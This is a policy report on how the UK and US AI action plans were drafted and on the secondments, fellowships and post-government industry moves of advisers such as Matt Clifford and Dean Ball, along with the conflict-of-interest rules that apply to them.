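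Sources describe Laura Gilbert's employment differently. Her OpenUK profile lists the Ellison Institute of Technology as her employer, with one day a week on secondment to the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) and another to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Ellison Institute describes her programme as joint work with TBI. Gilbert told openDemocracy that she returned briefly on secondment from the Ellison Institute to help move her technical team into DSIT and hand over to an interim replacement. She left again for TBI after four months, and her UKRI profile lists her as senior director of AI there.

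It probably matters little which of the two institutes employed her, given how closely they work together. Her explanation is reasonable, because a technical team that changes departments needs somebody who knows it. But the government could have kept her on its own payroll for those four months, which would have avoided questions about whose interests she was representing.

Faculty, a British AI company, lent a member of staff to Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow technology secretary, for one day a week over two months during the 2024 election campaign. Labour declared this as a donation worth £36,000, or roughly £4,000 a day. Kyle became technology secretary after the election, and in October 2024 Faculty sent someone to his department, DSIT, for four months. openDemocracy could not establish whether it was the same person.

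Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, worth £6m and £4.5m. Both came from other departments, and nothing published links them to the secondment. The £36,000 is more useful evidence because it is a market price for help that politicians otherwise don't think of as money.

The government told openDemocracy that it made "no apologies" for bringing in expertise from universities and industry, and that the usual ethics rules apply to every secondee. Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, called the secondments another sign that Britain was locking itself into dependence on large technology companies.

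### Fellowships in Congress and federal agencies

The United States relies more on fellowships. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, and TechCongress has done the same for technologists since the mid-2010s. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, recruits specialists in AI, biosecurity and other emerging technologies. It trains them and funds their placements in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Much of its money has come from Coefficient Giving.

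Politico reported in 2023 that Horizon fellows were working in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments and for congressional committees that deal with AI. Critics argued that the fellows, whose funders had ties to leading AI companies, were drawing Washington's attention to speculative catastrophes and away from present harms. They also suspected that the licensing rules favoured by many people in this network would protect the largest developers. Horizon says it operates independently of its funders and that the offices that host fellows direct their work.

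That defence addresses steering but not selection, since people who apply for a fellowship on the risks of new technology mostly care about those risks already. Scientists who apply for a fellowship in Congress presumably also already believe in research funding. An evaluator could learn more by comparing the bills and hearings later produced by offices that got a fellow with those from offices that asked for one and didn't get one.

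Companies also fund placements. Meta said in a UK government press release that it was "proud to help bring top British AI talent into government". Meta develops AI models that public bodies can use, so it has a more direct commercial interest in the outcome of placements than a foundation normally would.

### Matt Clifford and the chair of ARIA

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in start-ups. He led the UK's AI review for four to eight days a month in the summer of 2024, then became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser for one day a week. His job, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*, was to advise ministers on carrying out the plan from his own review. He was also the founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

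Clifford's appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs became public on 2 September 2026, after he had stopped advising the Prime Minister. He would handle the company's relations with governments outside North America, and he intended to go on chairing ARIA. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called holding both roles "a clear conflict of interest". On 7 September Clifford announced that he was leaving ARIA so that his new role wouldn't become "a distraction".

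Accounts differ on whether Matt Clifford chose to leave ARIA. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) notes that *The Guardian* described him as forced out by pressure from senior MPs, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* (Darling, 2026) reports him saying that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts can be true, because Onwurah had told the government that she would publish her letter and its reply, which is pressure even if nobody mentions resignation.

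The government had already approved the arrangement. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah in a letter that officials learned of the Anthropic job on 31 July and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and he could not use information from ARIA to help the company.

After Clifford resigned, McDonald kept him on as interim chair until 6 November, under a longer list of conditions. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic, and it had to report to the department every two weeks on its use of the safeguards. Clifford also had to stay out of discussions that might indirectly favour Anthropic by influencing the wider AI sector. McDonald only summarises the August measures, so some of these conditions may already have applied. If they didn't, the government restricted a two-month handover more tightly than an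 arrangement with no announced end.

Darling argues in openDemocracy that no recusal could have worked. ARIA's chair can see confidential information about British start-ups, and Anthropic bought at least four start-ups in 2026. A chair who leaves the room for one decision still knows what the agency knows about the other companies. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) reports that Onwurah thought questions remained after the resignation. One of her questions was whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal. McDonald's reply describes the safeguards in detail but gives no example of such a conflict.

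These letters are about ARIA, but some critics suspect more broadly that advisers who expect to work in industry will go easy on it. To show that Clifford did this, they would need evidence from 2024, when he led the review. He joined Anthropic two years later, and as a former investor he may well have been sympathetic to AI companies without any thought of working for one.

### Dean Ball, from institutes to the White House to OpenAI

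Ball's own *Biography* starts with the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, where he worked from 2014. He then moved to the Hoover Institution at Stanford and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where he wrote about AI. After that, he became a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and was the main staff drafter of the 2025 US AI Action Plan.

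He afterwards returned to think tanks as a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, with further posts at the AI policy group Fathom and the Heritage Foundation. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that he would join on 6 July to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) describes the team's subjects as the risks of frontier AI, its effects on jobs, and relations between AI developers, governments and society.

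Ball had worked for market-friendly institutes for about a decade before he entered government. OpenAI probably hired him partly for views he already held, so his career is poor evidence that the company changed them. But OpenAI did gain someone who knows which ideas the drafters dropped from the plan and why.

Ball's continuing think tank role is easier to criticise. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile, lists him as both a non-resident senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and an OpenAI executive. Anyone who reads a paper he publishes as a fellow should know that he also works for OpenAI. Darling says that Ball was shocked when people attributed his online comments to his employer, and argues that a company executive can't expect the public to treat him as independent. Darling seems right about how readers should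 treat Ball, though that doesn't make Ball's arguments wrong.

### Expertise, and whose

The argument for this movement is that governments don't know enough about AI and can't learn it quickly from reports. *Improving ethical standards in government* (Durrant, Haddon and colleagues, 2021), written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, during a lobbying scandal, calls for tighter rules but still argues that exchange between business and government improves policy and the civil service's skills. The case is stronger than usual in AI because the companies know things about their own models that nobody else does.

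Governments also lose knowledge through their own decisions. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* reports a warning from the Institute for Government that abolishing DSIT could reduce the state's focus, expertise and coordination. A department that keeps reorganising will depend more on outsiders who remember what it tried before.

The main weakness in this argument is that it justifies bringing in outsiders, but not these particular ones. TBI could spare a senior adviser for 11 months. The staff of a small charity that helps people challenge automated benefit decisions may know just as much about how AI fails in public services, but the charity couldn't spare one of them for that long. When employers pay for placements, the organisations with money decide which expertise government gets for free. A department could avoid much of this by advertising its placements and paying for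 them itself, which would cost very little compared with most government technology contracts.

Career incentives are harder to fix. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy one, and may not notice how this affects their decisions. Banning officials from later taking industry jobs would remove that reason, but would also put off many of the people government most wants to hire.

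### Conflict-of-interest and cooling-off rules

In the UK, the Business Appointment Rules apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave, and normally to junior ones for one year. People in the top grades must apply for approval of any new job. Others must apply only in certain circumstances, such as when they dealt officially with the new employer in their last two years or when the job involves lobbying government. Permanent secretaries, who run departments, normally wait at least three months before starting a new job. They and officials one grade below usually face a two-year ban on lobbying.

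The Business Appointment Rules don't stop many people from moving. An outside committee advised on the most senior cases until October 2025, when the government gave its work to two other bodies. Its chair at the time, Lord Pickles, told MPs that it had dealt with 108 Crown servants in a year when 34,000 people left the civil service. Departments handled the rest, and he said their standards varied considerably. *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* (Allott, 2026) reports that a 2026 review by the Ethics and Integrity Commission found that breaches bring bad publicity but no meaningful sanction. The commission wants the government to explore penalties, including for employers, but warns that legal enforcement could deter talented people from joining government.

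Contractors, consultants and others who help government without joining it "are not covered at all", Pickles said in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). Two groups important to AI policy are still either not covered or only partly covered.

The rules on jobs after government mention civil servants whom a department lends to other organisations, but not outsiders who join a department on secondment while still employed elsewhere. Any restriction on what these outsiders do afterwards has to come from the secondment agreement, and the Welsh Government (2026) tells its managers to make sure that the agreement includes one where it applies. Departments don't normally publish these agreements, so the public can't tell what Westgarth's agreement required.

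Ministers also appoint some people directly, such as Clifford when he advised the Prime Minister. The UK government's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026) says these appointees are not civil servants and are normally unpaid. They must declare their interests and stay out of matters where they might be biased. The model terms forbid them to disclose confidential information even after they leave, but contain no waiting period or lobbying ban. A senior full-time special adviser would have needed approval to join Anthropic within two years of leaving government.

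Applying the full rules to every appointee would be excessive. Murray's list includes three "AI Ambassadors" who give two days a year, one of whom, Raia Hadsell, works for Google DeepMind. Few such people would accept a two-year restriction for so small a role. The rules would be more reasonable for someone who advises the Prime Minister one day a week. Time spent and access to ministers would be a better test of who should be covered than whether the person draws a government salary.

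American law comes closer to that test in the executive branch. It is a crime for federal staff to work on a matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating a job. Agencies can borrow people from universities and some non-profits that go on paying them, but the main conflict-of-interest laws still apply to anyone on loan.

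Former federal officials may never represent someone else before the government on a specific contract, grant or case that they personally worked on. Senior officials are also barred from lobbying their old agency, usually for one year. These laws don't stop anyone from taking a job at an AI company or, in most cases, from advising it privately. The lifetime ban doesn't cover general policy, so drafting the AI Action Plan wouldn't prevent Ball from discussing it with officials on OpenAI's behalf. He left the White House in the summer of 2025, so even if he was senior enough for the one-year ban to apply, it had almost expired when he started at OpenAI.

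Congress has looser rules than the executive branch. The criminal law on financial conflicts of interest doesn't apply to congressional staff. The one-year ban on lobbying after leaving applies only to staff above a certain salary, so it wouldn't normally cover a fellow on an outside stipend. The Senate does require outsiders who work full time in one of its offices for more than 90 days a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct.

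Pickles suggested something similar for Britain in 2021. Anyone who comes in to help would sign a published memorandum setting out their responsibilities and the restrictions on them after they leave. The 2026 guidance partly does this for ministers' appointees by requiring departments to publish what each one is there to do. Departments can still decide whether to publish an appointee's outside interests.

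## How the US AI Action Plan was written

On the day he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which RAND staff had helped to draft. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The aim, quoted in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that the order stated its policy in only one sentence.

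The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists more than 90 recommended actions for federal agencies under three headings: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It has no force of law and relies on powers and budgets that agencies already had.

Three of the president's advisers signed the plan. Michael Kratsios ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), David Sacks was special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio was both Secretary of State and national security adviser. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter, worked for Kratsios.

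### Ten thousand comments

OSTP asked the public for ideas on 6 February and accepted them until 15 March. It published the 10,068 responses in late April. Because the responses concerned a plan rather than a regulation, officials had no legal duty to answer them or explain what they rejected.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, quickly turned the responses into a searchable database. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), 9,313 of the responses came from individuals. About 95% of those dealt with AI and copyright, often from an artist's point of view, and most were very short and hostile to AI. IFP picked out 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations. The table compares some of its counts with what the plan did. A recommendation could fall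 under more than one topic.

| Topic | Recommendations | What the plan did |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | Faster permits, federal land for data centres, goals for the electricity grid |
| Security | 721 | A centre for sharing threat information, standards for high-security data centres |
| Skills and immigration | 662 | Training and retraining, but nothing on immigration |
| Evidence of AI's risks | 605 | Government testing and research, but no duty on developers to test |
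| Government purchasing | 476 | A shared purchasing system and wider access to AI for staff |
| Export controls | 194 | Stronger enforcement and new controls on chipmaking equipment |
| Open-source AI | 156 | General support |

These aren't necessarily the most popular topics, because IFP gave detailed counts only for subjects it works on. Regulation and standards was among the most common topics, as was data and intellectual property, but IFP published no breakdown of either.

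*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper, used a language model to sort every response. It counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and their investors, and 9,318 from "civil society", and discarded 485 as vague or off-topic. It concludes that industry and civil society have fundamentally different visions of how to govern AI. But its civil society group includes JPMorgan Chase, trade associations and every individual who wrote in. Most of the numerical gap must therefore be between technology companies and people worried about copyright.

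Their close reading of 45 submissions is more useful because it shows how much the companies disagreed. OpenAI, Google and Meta wanted federal law to override state AI laws. IBM and Microsoft emphasized documentation and trust more. Anthropic wanted the government to require national security tests of powerful models if there was evidence of critical risks.

### The drafter

Ball joined OSTP in mid-April (MeriTalk, *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*), a month after the comment period closed. He left on 11 August and soon gave two long interviews, for *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025) and Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. He said OSTP had recruited him largely to lead the drafting, and that by late April the text was about 75% similar to the published version.

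That is roughly two weeks after he arrived. Ball attributes this to having done most of the research before he joined, and he advises others to do the same: "You have to come in with ideas fully baked." OSTP had also been responsible for the plan since January. Ball says he led the drafting for the "vast majority" of the process, so some text may have existed before he arrived, but neither interview makes clear how much.

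The public comments probably improved individual passages of the plan more than they set its direction, which was in place within days of the comments' publication. Ball told Statecraft that a small number were extremely useful, including some on how to power data centres, a subject he had to learn quickly. Dairy farmers' groups raised uses of AI that he had never considered. On launch day, in *America's AI Action Plan*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called the public's input "essential".

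Getting agencies to agree took the next two and a half months. Interested agencies normally comment on a whole document, but Ball sent each one only the passages that concerned it and ran what he describes as 20 to 40 small negotiations at once. Other White House offices saw the full text about a month before publication, and agencies saw it only at the end. Ball wanted to prevent leaks and avoid comments from officials with no stake in a passage. He also used AI to simulate agencies' objections before they made them.

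This procedure gave one staff member a lot of power. When two agencies wanted different things, Ball said, "the person who adjudicates is the person who holds the pen". He also had few colleagues to compete with, because OSTP had only 25 to 30 staff, compared with about 150 under Biden, according to accounts Ball had heard. In late May, Rubio reorganised the National Security Council, which usually dominates technology policy, and much of its AI work passed to Ball.

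Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the plan included everything he had deeply cared about and pushed for. He may have been very influential, or he may have pushed only for things his superiors would accept. He describes White House job interviews that tested whether candidates could predict the president's view on an issue and argue for it. Such interviews would favour people who push only for what their superiors will accept.

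Ball's account is the most detailed available, but he is describing his own success, and Kratsios, Sacks and the agencies might divide the credit differently. The interviews contain little about what Sacks contributed to the text. IFP also has a stake in the story. It lobbied for measures in the plan, analysed the comments on it and published the main interview with Ball, the plan's drafter. The *Statecraft* interviewer works at IFP and is a friend of Ball's.

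Trump launched the plan at a Washington summit called "Winning the AI Race". Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names the hosts as the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings together politicians and technology investors, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Trump also signed three executive orders there, which do bind agencies. They covered data centre permits, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in AI that the government buys. None dealt with testing models for dangerous capabilities.

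### Where four measures came from

In this comparison, a link is *documented* if someone with direct knowledge connects the proposal to the text. It is *plausible* if an earlier proposal was specific and had a likely route to the drafter. It is *unproven* if the proposal and the text match but officials could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

| Measure | Earlier proposal | Wording in the plan | Link |
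|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Anthropic: "comprehensive national security evaluations for powerful AI models" | Evaluate models "for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Plausible |
| AI for federal staff | Foundation for American Innovation: public-sector use must keep "pace with the private sector" | Access for "all employees whose work could benefit" | Unproven |
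| Checking where chips are | Foundation for American Innovation and several commenters: location features for chips | "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" | Plausible |
| Data centres on federal land | IFP: leases with security conditions | "Make Federal lands available for data center construction" | Documented, but Ball rejected the conditions |

**Testing advanced models.** *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of favourable reactions, quotes Anthropic saying that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. Anthropic had asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute. The plan put the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in charge of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Other commenters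 had also asked for a well-funded testing body, so the idea can't be credited to Anthropic alone. The plan relies on developers' cooperation and doesn't include the mandatory tests Anthropic wanted.

The research passages also have mixed origins. The White House wanted DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, control research looks for ways to keep a system from causing harm even if it misbehaves, and robustness research makes models harder to trick. IFP found a group of comments asking DARPA to fund work on explaining and securing AI models, which closely matches the plan. But in November 2024 Ball had already written a proposal for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously, so he may not have needed the comments.

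The plan justifies this research mainly by its military value. Officials can't easily use AI where lives are at stake if nobody can predict what it will do, and better understanding would let the armed forces use it more. Here again, the plan presents a safety concern as a matter of competition. That helped get the research into the plan, but a government that accepts only this reason may lose interest once models are reliable enough for military use.

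On biosecurity, the White House proposed requiring institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Enforcement would replace voluntary promises. The requirement would apply to laboratories and their suppliers but not to AI developers.

The AI Action Plan calls for federal agencies to give frontier language models to every employee who could benefit, as far as practicable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Reacting to the AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the institute's earlier argument that the spread of powerful AI is manageable only if government adopts it as fast as business does. But the plan cites two memos that the White House budget office had already issued on speeding up agencies' use and purchase of AI. Microsoft, which sells AI to government, had also asked for more use of American models in defence and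 intelligence. The institute's contribution can't be separated from these other sources.

The same institute claims overlaps with the plan on several other measures, including support for focused research organisations, set up to solve one scientific problem in a limited time. Ball was affiliated with the institute before he entered government, lists it among the publishers of his earlier policy work, and rejoined it 19 days after the plan's launch. The overlaps may mean that the institute persuaded him, or that he and his colleagues there had agreed for years. If they had already agreed, the institute's influence would have come earlier, through the people it published and employed, and comparing submissions with the plan would not detect it.

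**Checking where chips are.** The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by shipping through other countries. Chips that can report their location would make smuggling harder. The Foundation for American Innovation says it had advocated this approach, and some commenters asked for something similar. Just Security notes that Anthropic and the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, also pressed for action on smuggling, but through agreements with other governments.

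The case for think tank influence is stronger on export controls than on agency use. IFP found that think tanks concentrated on security and export controls more than other organisations did, and IAPP found that the plan went further on export controls than the comments as a whole. So the drafters seem to have been closer to the think tanks on this subject than to the average submission. The commitment is weak, though, as Ball stresses that the text only promises to explore the measure. He calls it one of the more controversial in the plan and says he isn't technical enough to know what is feasible.

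**Data centres on federal land.** This is the best documented of the four proposals because Ball discusses it by name, but the think tank behind it, IFP, mostly lost the argument. Ball told Statecraft that IFP's Tim Fist wanted the government to lease land to data centre developers and attach conditions such as cybersecurity guarantees. Ball thought that a lack of land wasn't holding developers back, that the government would make a bad landlord, and that any later administration could write whatever it liked into the leases. He "turned down the volume" on the proposal and put more emphasis on private land.

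IFP replies that the point of using federal land is to have a single authority in charge of approvals. The idea also had other sources. Biden had issued a 30-page order on it, which Trump rescinded, and the Foundation for American Innovation credits its own director of infrastructure policy. In September 2025 the Energy Department invited proposals for data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and required a security plan from bidders. This requirement matched, or nearly matched, the condition that IFP had proposed and the drafter had turned down.

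Claims of credit mean little without this kind of detail, because the plan has more than 90 actions and drew thousands of suggestions, so almost any organisation could find a match. The National Association of Wholesaler-Distributors also said the plan reflected several of its recommendations, and the Business Software Alliance said it advanced some of theirs. The Heritage Foundation, whose statement also appears in the White House collection, praised the plan's stance on ideological bias without claiming to have written any of it. IAPP found that only a few organisations made that stance a priority in their comments. Ball traces it to Trump's campaign and the Republican platform, and says the issue was part of what drew him to AI policy.

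### What commenters asked for and didn't get

IAPP compared the plan with comments from 755 organisations. The drafters took up calls for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and business. They left out common requests for a national privacy law, guidance on copyright, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

Copyright is the plan's most striking omission. The word doesn't appear in it, although close to 9,000 people had written about the subject. The publishers' trade association asked the administration to promote licensing and to condemn the use of pirate sites for training, according to Publishers Weekly's *AAP Urges White House to Prioritize Copyright in AI Action Plan*. A coalition that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic asked it to protect developers' right to analyse publicly available data, in a submission from Avoq (2025). In his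 speech at the launch, Trump warned against enforcing copyright so strictly that it held back innovation, which was much closer to the companies' position.

The plan itself did not give the companies what they wanted on state laws. Congress had just dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation, and the drafters settled for telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding. Trump did ask for a single federal standard in his speech. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that he had opposed a moratorium before joining the government. He also called it "complete insanity" to think companies could escape state laws and liability just by publishing safety documents. OpenAI, which had argued for overriding state laws, hired him a year later.

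Civil rights and consumer groups wanted a different kind of plan. Carvão and colleagues describe several of their submissions:

- The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights proposed legally enforceable bias audits and impact assessments, citing wrongful arrests and people denied loans, housing or jobs.
- The Electronic Frontier Foundation wanted public notice and comment before government buys AI, particularly for policing, so that outsiders could weed out products that don't work.
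- The Association for Computing Machinery's US policy committee asked for records of data and decisions that would let people harmed by a system seek redress.

New America, a think tank in Washington, tried to appeal to the administration's goal of wider AI adoption. It argued that people won't use AI they don't trust, and that trust depends on systems being safe, effective and fair. The White House accepted that distrust slows adoption, but its remedies were mostly national standards, places to test AI tools and a "try-first" culture.

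The decision to use only existing powers and money explains some of these omissions. A national privacy law needs Congress, so the plan could not have included one among its actions. The administration left out the Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposal because it wanted something else. It had the power to act on the proposal, since the White House can tell agencies how to buy software, and the plan does so by requiring that the AI they buy be free of ideological bias.

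Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had submitted its own proposals for a more competitive AI industry, called the plan a handout to powerful companies. Its lawyer Nicholas Garcia still thought some of the experts' comments had reached the White House, citing the work on evaluations. Allies had complaints too. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the section on free speech should have dealt with AI-enabled surveillance. Axios' *What we're hearing on the AI action plan* (2025) reported that a Silicon Valley business group called the language of the order on ideological bias ambiguous.

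### The streams model and the drafter's discretion

In Kingdon's terms, the election opened the policy window and the 180-day deadline kept it short. The rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which OpenAI cited in its submission, made it easier to argue that competition was a problem, but no accident or scandal opened the window. Public opinion didn't open it either, since the comments arrived after Trump had commissioned the plan, and most were about a subject the drafters left out.

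The sequence resembles the garbage can model that Kingdon started from. Trump ordered a plan first, and the people writing it then looked for proposals to put in it. Many were ready, including those on chip location, federal land, faster permits and model testing, and Ball had several of his own.

Ball wanted a section on agriculture but dropped it because he didn't find enough proposals he was confident in. He also wished the passages on the electricity grid had been more specific, but said the ideas were too complicated to finish in time. He would have been unusually receptive to a well-developed grid proposal from an outside group in April 2025. These gaps support Cairney's advice to have a solution ready before an issue gets attention. They are better evidence for it than the successes, because here the drafter was willing but the proposals were missing.

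The model fits Ball less well. A policy entrepreneur normally has to persuade whoever controls the text, but for about three months Ball was both the entrepreneur and the person controlling it. The advocacy coalition framework fits his case better, since a new government had hired someone from its own side who arrived with proposals. It also explains why the artists failed on copyright. They had a clear problem and ready remedies such as licensing, but no ally among the drafters.

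A different drafter would probably have kept the plan's main direction, because Trump had committed to dominance, deregulation and AI free of "woke" ideas, and nearly every large company wanted more data centres and energy. Someone closer to IFP might have made federal land a central part of the plan, with security conditions attached. Someone from the part of the Republican coalition that distrusts large technology companies might have included children's safety, which Ball mentions as one of that group's concerns.

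The passages on interpretability and control seem the most likely to have depended on Ball. Few voters had asked for them, and IFP found that the leading AI developers mostly avoided discussing risk in their submissions. Ball had argued since the election that conservatives could care about AI safety, though he suspected that some Democrats had used it to promote a political agenda. A drafter who shared his suspicion but not his interest in safety could easily have dropped this research as well as the references to misinformation and diversity, which the plan removes from federal guidance on AI risk.

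But agencies might have put it back. The Defense Department has its own reasons to want predictable systems, and Ball says some measures that look hard to agree on from the outside were easy because the agency concerned already cared about them. If the text OSTP had before Ball arrived in mid-April already contained a research programme on interpretability and control, he mattered less to the plan's safety passages than his interviews suggest.

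## How the UK AI Opportunities Action Plan was written

The British government had an outsider write its AI plan, which it published six months before the American one. Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024, and within days Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, commissioned the plan from the investor Matt Clifford. The government published it on 13 January 2025, according to a ministerial statement in the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) makes 50 recommendations, and ministers replied to each one the day it was published, so readers can compare what Clifford asked for with what the government promised.

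### Labour and TBI before the plan

TBI already knew many of the new ministers. Geoghegan and colleagues report that its staff advised Labour in opposition. Kyle had been an adviser during Blair's second term, and many people in Keir Starmer's Downing Street were close to Blair. On 9 July Blair told TBI's Future of Britain conference that AI was the "game-changer" the new government needed. Digital Health News' *Blair Institute calls for crash programme of digital health records* reports that Wes Streeting, the health secretary, spoke at the same conference.

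Patrick Vallance was a strategic counsellor at TBI when he wrote the foreword to its paper on NHS data in May 2024. In July, Starmer made him science minister in Kyle's department.

These ties got TBI a hearing, but they are weak evidence that it persuaded anyone. Ministers who had worked with Blair and shared his enthusiasm for technology might have wanted a similar plan without reading anything his institute published.

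### Who worked on the text

Clifford led the review part-time until 3 September 2024, with a small team in Kyle's department. He didn't list the team's members or the people they consulted, and the UK government has published nothing comparable to the 10,068 comments that the US government collected. Two of the plan's 19 footnotes cite interviews with business leaders in August 2024, and no footnote mentions interviews with anyone else.

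The footnotes also give some idea of when the work ended. Several give the date when someone last checked a web source, mostly 15 October 2024 but in one case 3 December, so the team was still editing three months after Clifford's term ended. Tom Westgarth, whom TBI lent to the department, arrived in November, so he could have worked on the last drafts as well as on the government's reply. His arrival can't explain the plan's only footnote to a TBI paper, because that source was checked on 15 October.

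Ministers must have seen the recommendations well before publication. Clifford proposed "AI Growth Zones", areas where data centres would get faster planning approval and easier access to power, and suggested Culham, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, as a pilot site. The government's reply, published the same day as the plan, named Culham as the first zone. If ministers disliked other ideas, Clifford could have dropped them before anyone outside government saw them, and only earlier drafts would show the change.

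### Fifty recommendations and 47 agreements

The UK government agreed with 47 of the 50 recommendations in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) and partially agreed with two. On the remaining one, about copyright, it replied only that it had launched a consultation.

Clifford's main argument was that Britain risked more by preparing too little for AI than by preparing too much. If AI progress slowed, the country would still benefit from better computers and trained people. If progress continued, Britain would need a stake in the technology to have any say over it. He recommended more public computing power, better access to data, training, lighter regulation and much wider use of AI by government and business.

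The word "agree" hid large differences in what the government was willing to do:

| Number | What Clifford recommended | What the government promised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An infrastructure plan with a 10-year investment commitment | A computing strategy and a 10-year "roadmap" |
| 7–12 | Six steps on public and private data, including the release of at least five public data sets | The same reply six times, that the department would "explore" how to do it |
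| 23 | More support for the AI Safety Institute and quick clarity on rules for frontier models | Consultation on a law for the most powerful models, and legal status for the institute |
| 36 | Pay for AI specialists of at least 75% of the private-sector rate | More work on hiring outside talent |

The law firm Taylor Wessing warned clients in *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) that much of the detail would not arrive before the spring.

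### Whose ideas Clifford used

The labels "documented", "plausible" and "unproven" mean the same here as they did for the American plan.

The documented links come from the footnotes in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford cited TBI once, referring to its 2024 paper *Governing in the Age of AI* when discussing the hiring of AI specialists. He cited the Startup Coalition, a trade body for technology start-ups, on the cost and complexity of visas. He also cited a CSET study of American cybersecurity contests for the idea of using school competitions to attract overlooked groups to AI. Coefficient Giving funded the launch of CSET, which is based at Georgetown.

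| Measure | Earlier proposal or source | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and paying AI specialists | TBI, cited in the plan | Documented |
| Easier visas for AI talent | Startup Coalition, cited in the plan | Documented |
| School competitions in AI | CSET, cited in the plan | Documented |
| Treating public data as an asset with a value | TBI's paper on NHS data, with Vallance's foreword | Plausible |
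| Building the National Data Library | Labour's manifesto; TBI's main paper on it came out after the plan | Unproven for TBI |

A footnote proves only that the drafters used a source, and it may not lead to government action. The government agreed to the recommendation that cited TBI, but its reply mentioned none of the three measures in it: a technical career stream, the pay benchmark and a technical screening process for recruits. The Startup Coalition got only partial agreement on visas, but a year later the government had widened several visa routes and offered to refund researchers' fees.

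The Brazilian news organisation Agência Pública, which published a version of the TBI investigation, says in *Inside Tony Blair's Toxic Tech Lobbying Machine* that the plan "echoes many of TBI's policy positions", but the article doesn't list them. Most people in the field shared many of TBI's positions, such as support for more computing power and better training.

Some of the closest matches are with Clifford's own career. He wanted public computing power to be allocated by directors with a lot of autonomy, and named the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which he chaired, as a model. His last recommendation was a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that could invest in start-ups, incubate them and join their funding rounds. He had co-founded a company that does similar investing. Ministers settled much of the plan's direction when they chose him to write it.

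### NHS data, the strongest case for TBI

The best-documented example of TBI's ideas appearing in government policy is in the NHS ten-year plan, which ministers published in July 2025. TBI had set out the ideas in May 2024, in the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2024). Thousands of organisations control parts of England's patient data, and researchers can wait months for access. TBI called for "two radical actions":

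- **A single point of access.** Approved researchers would use one service to find, request and analyse anonymised data, and to recruit patients for clinical trials.
- **A home outside the NHS.** A new company, the National Data Trust, would run the service. Government and the NHS would own 70% of it and private investors 30%.

TBI argued that the NHS was a bad place for such a service because it reorganises too often, struggles to carry money over from one year to the next and can't pay enough to attract data specialists.

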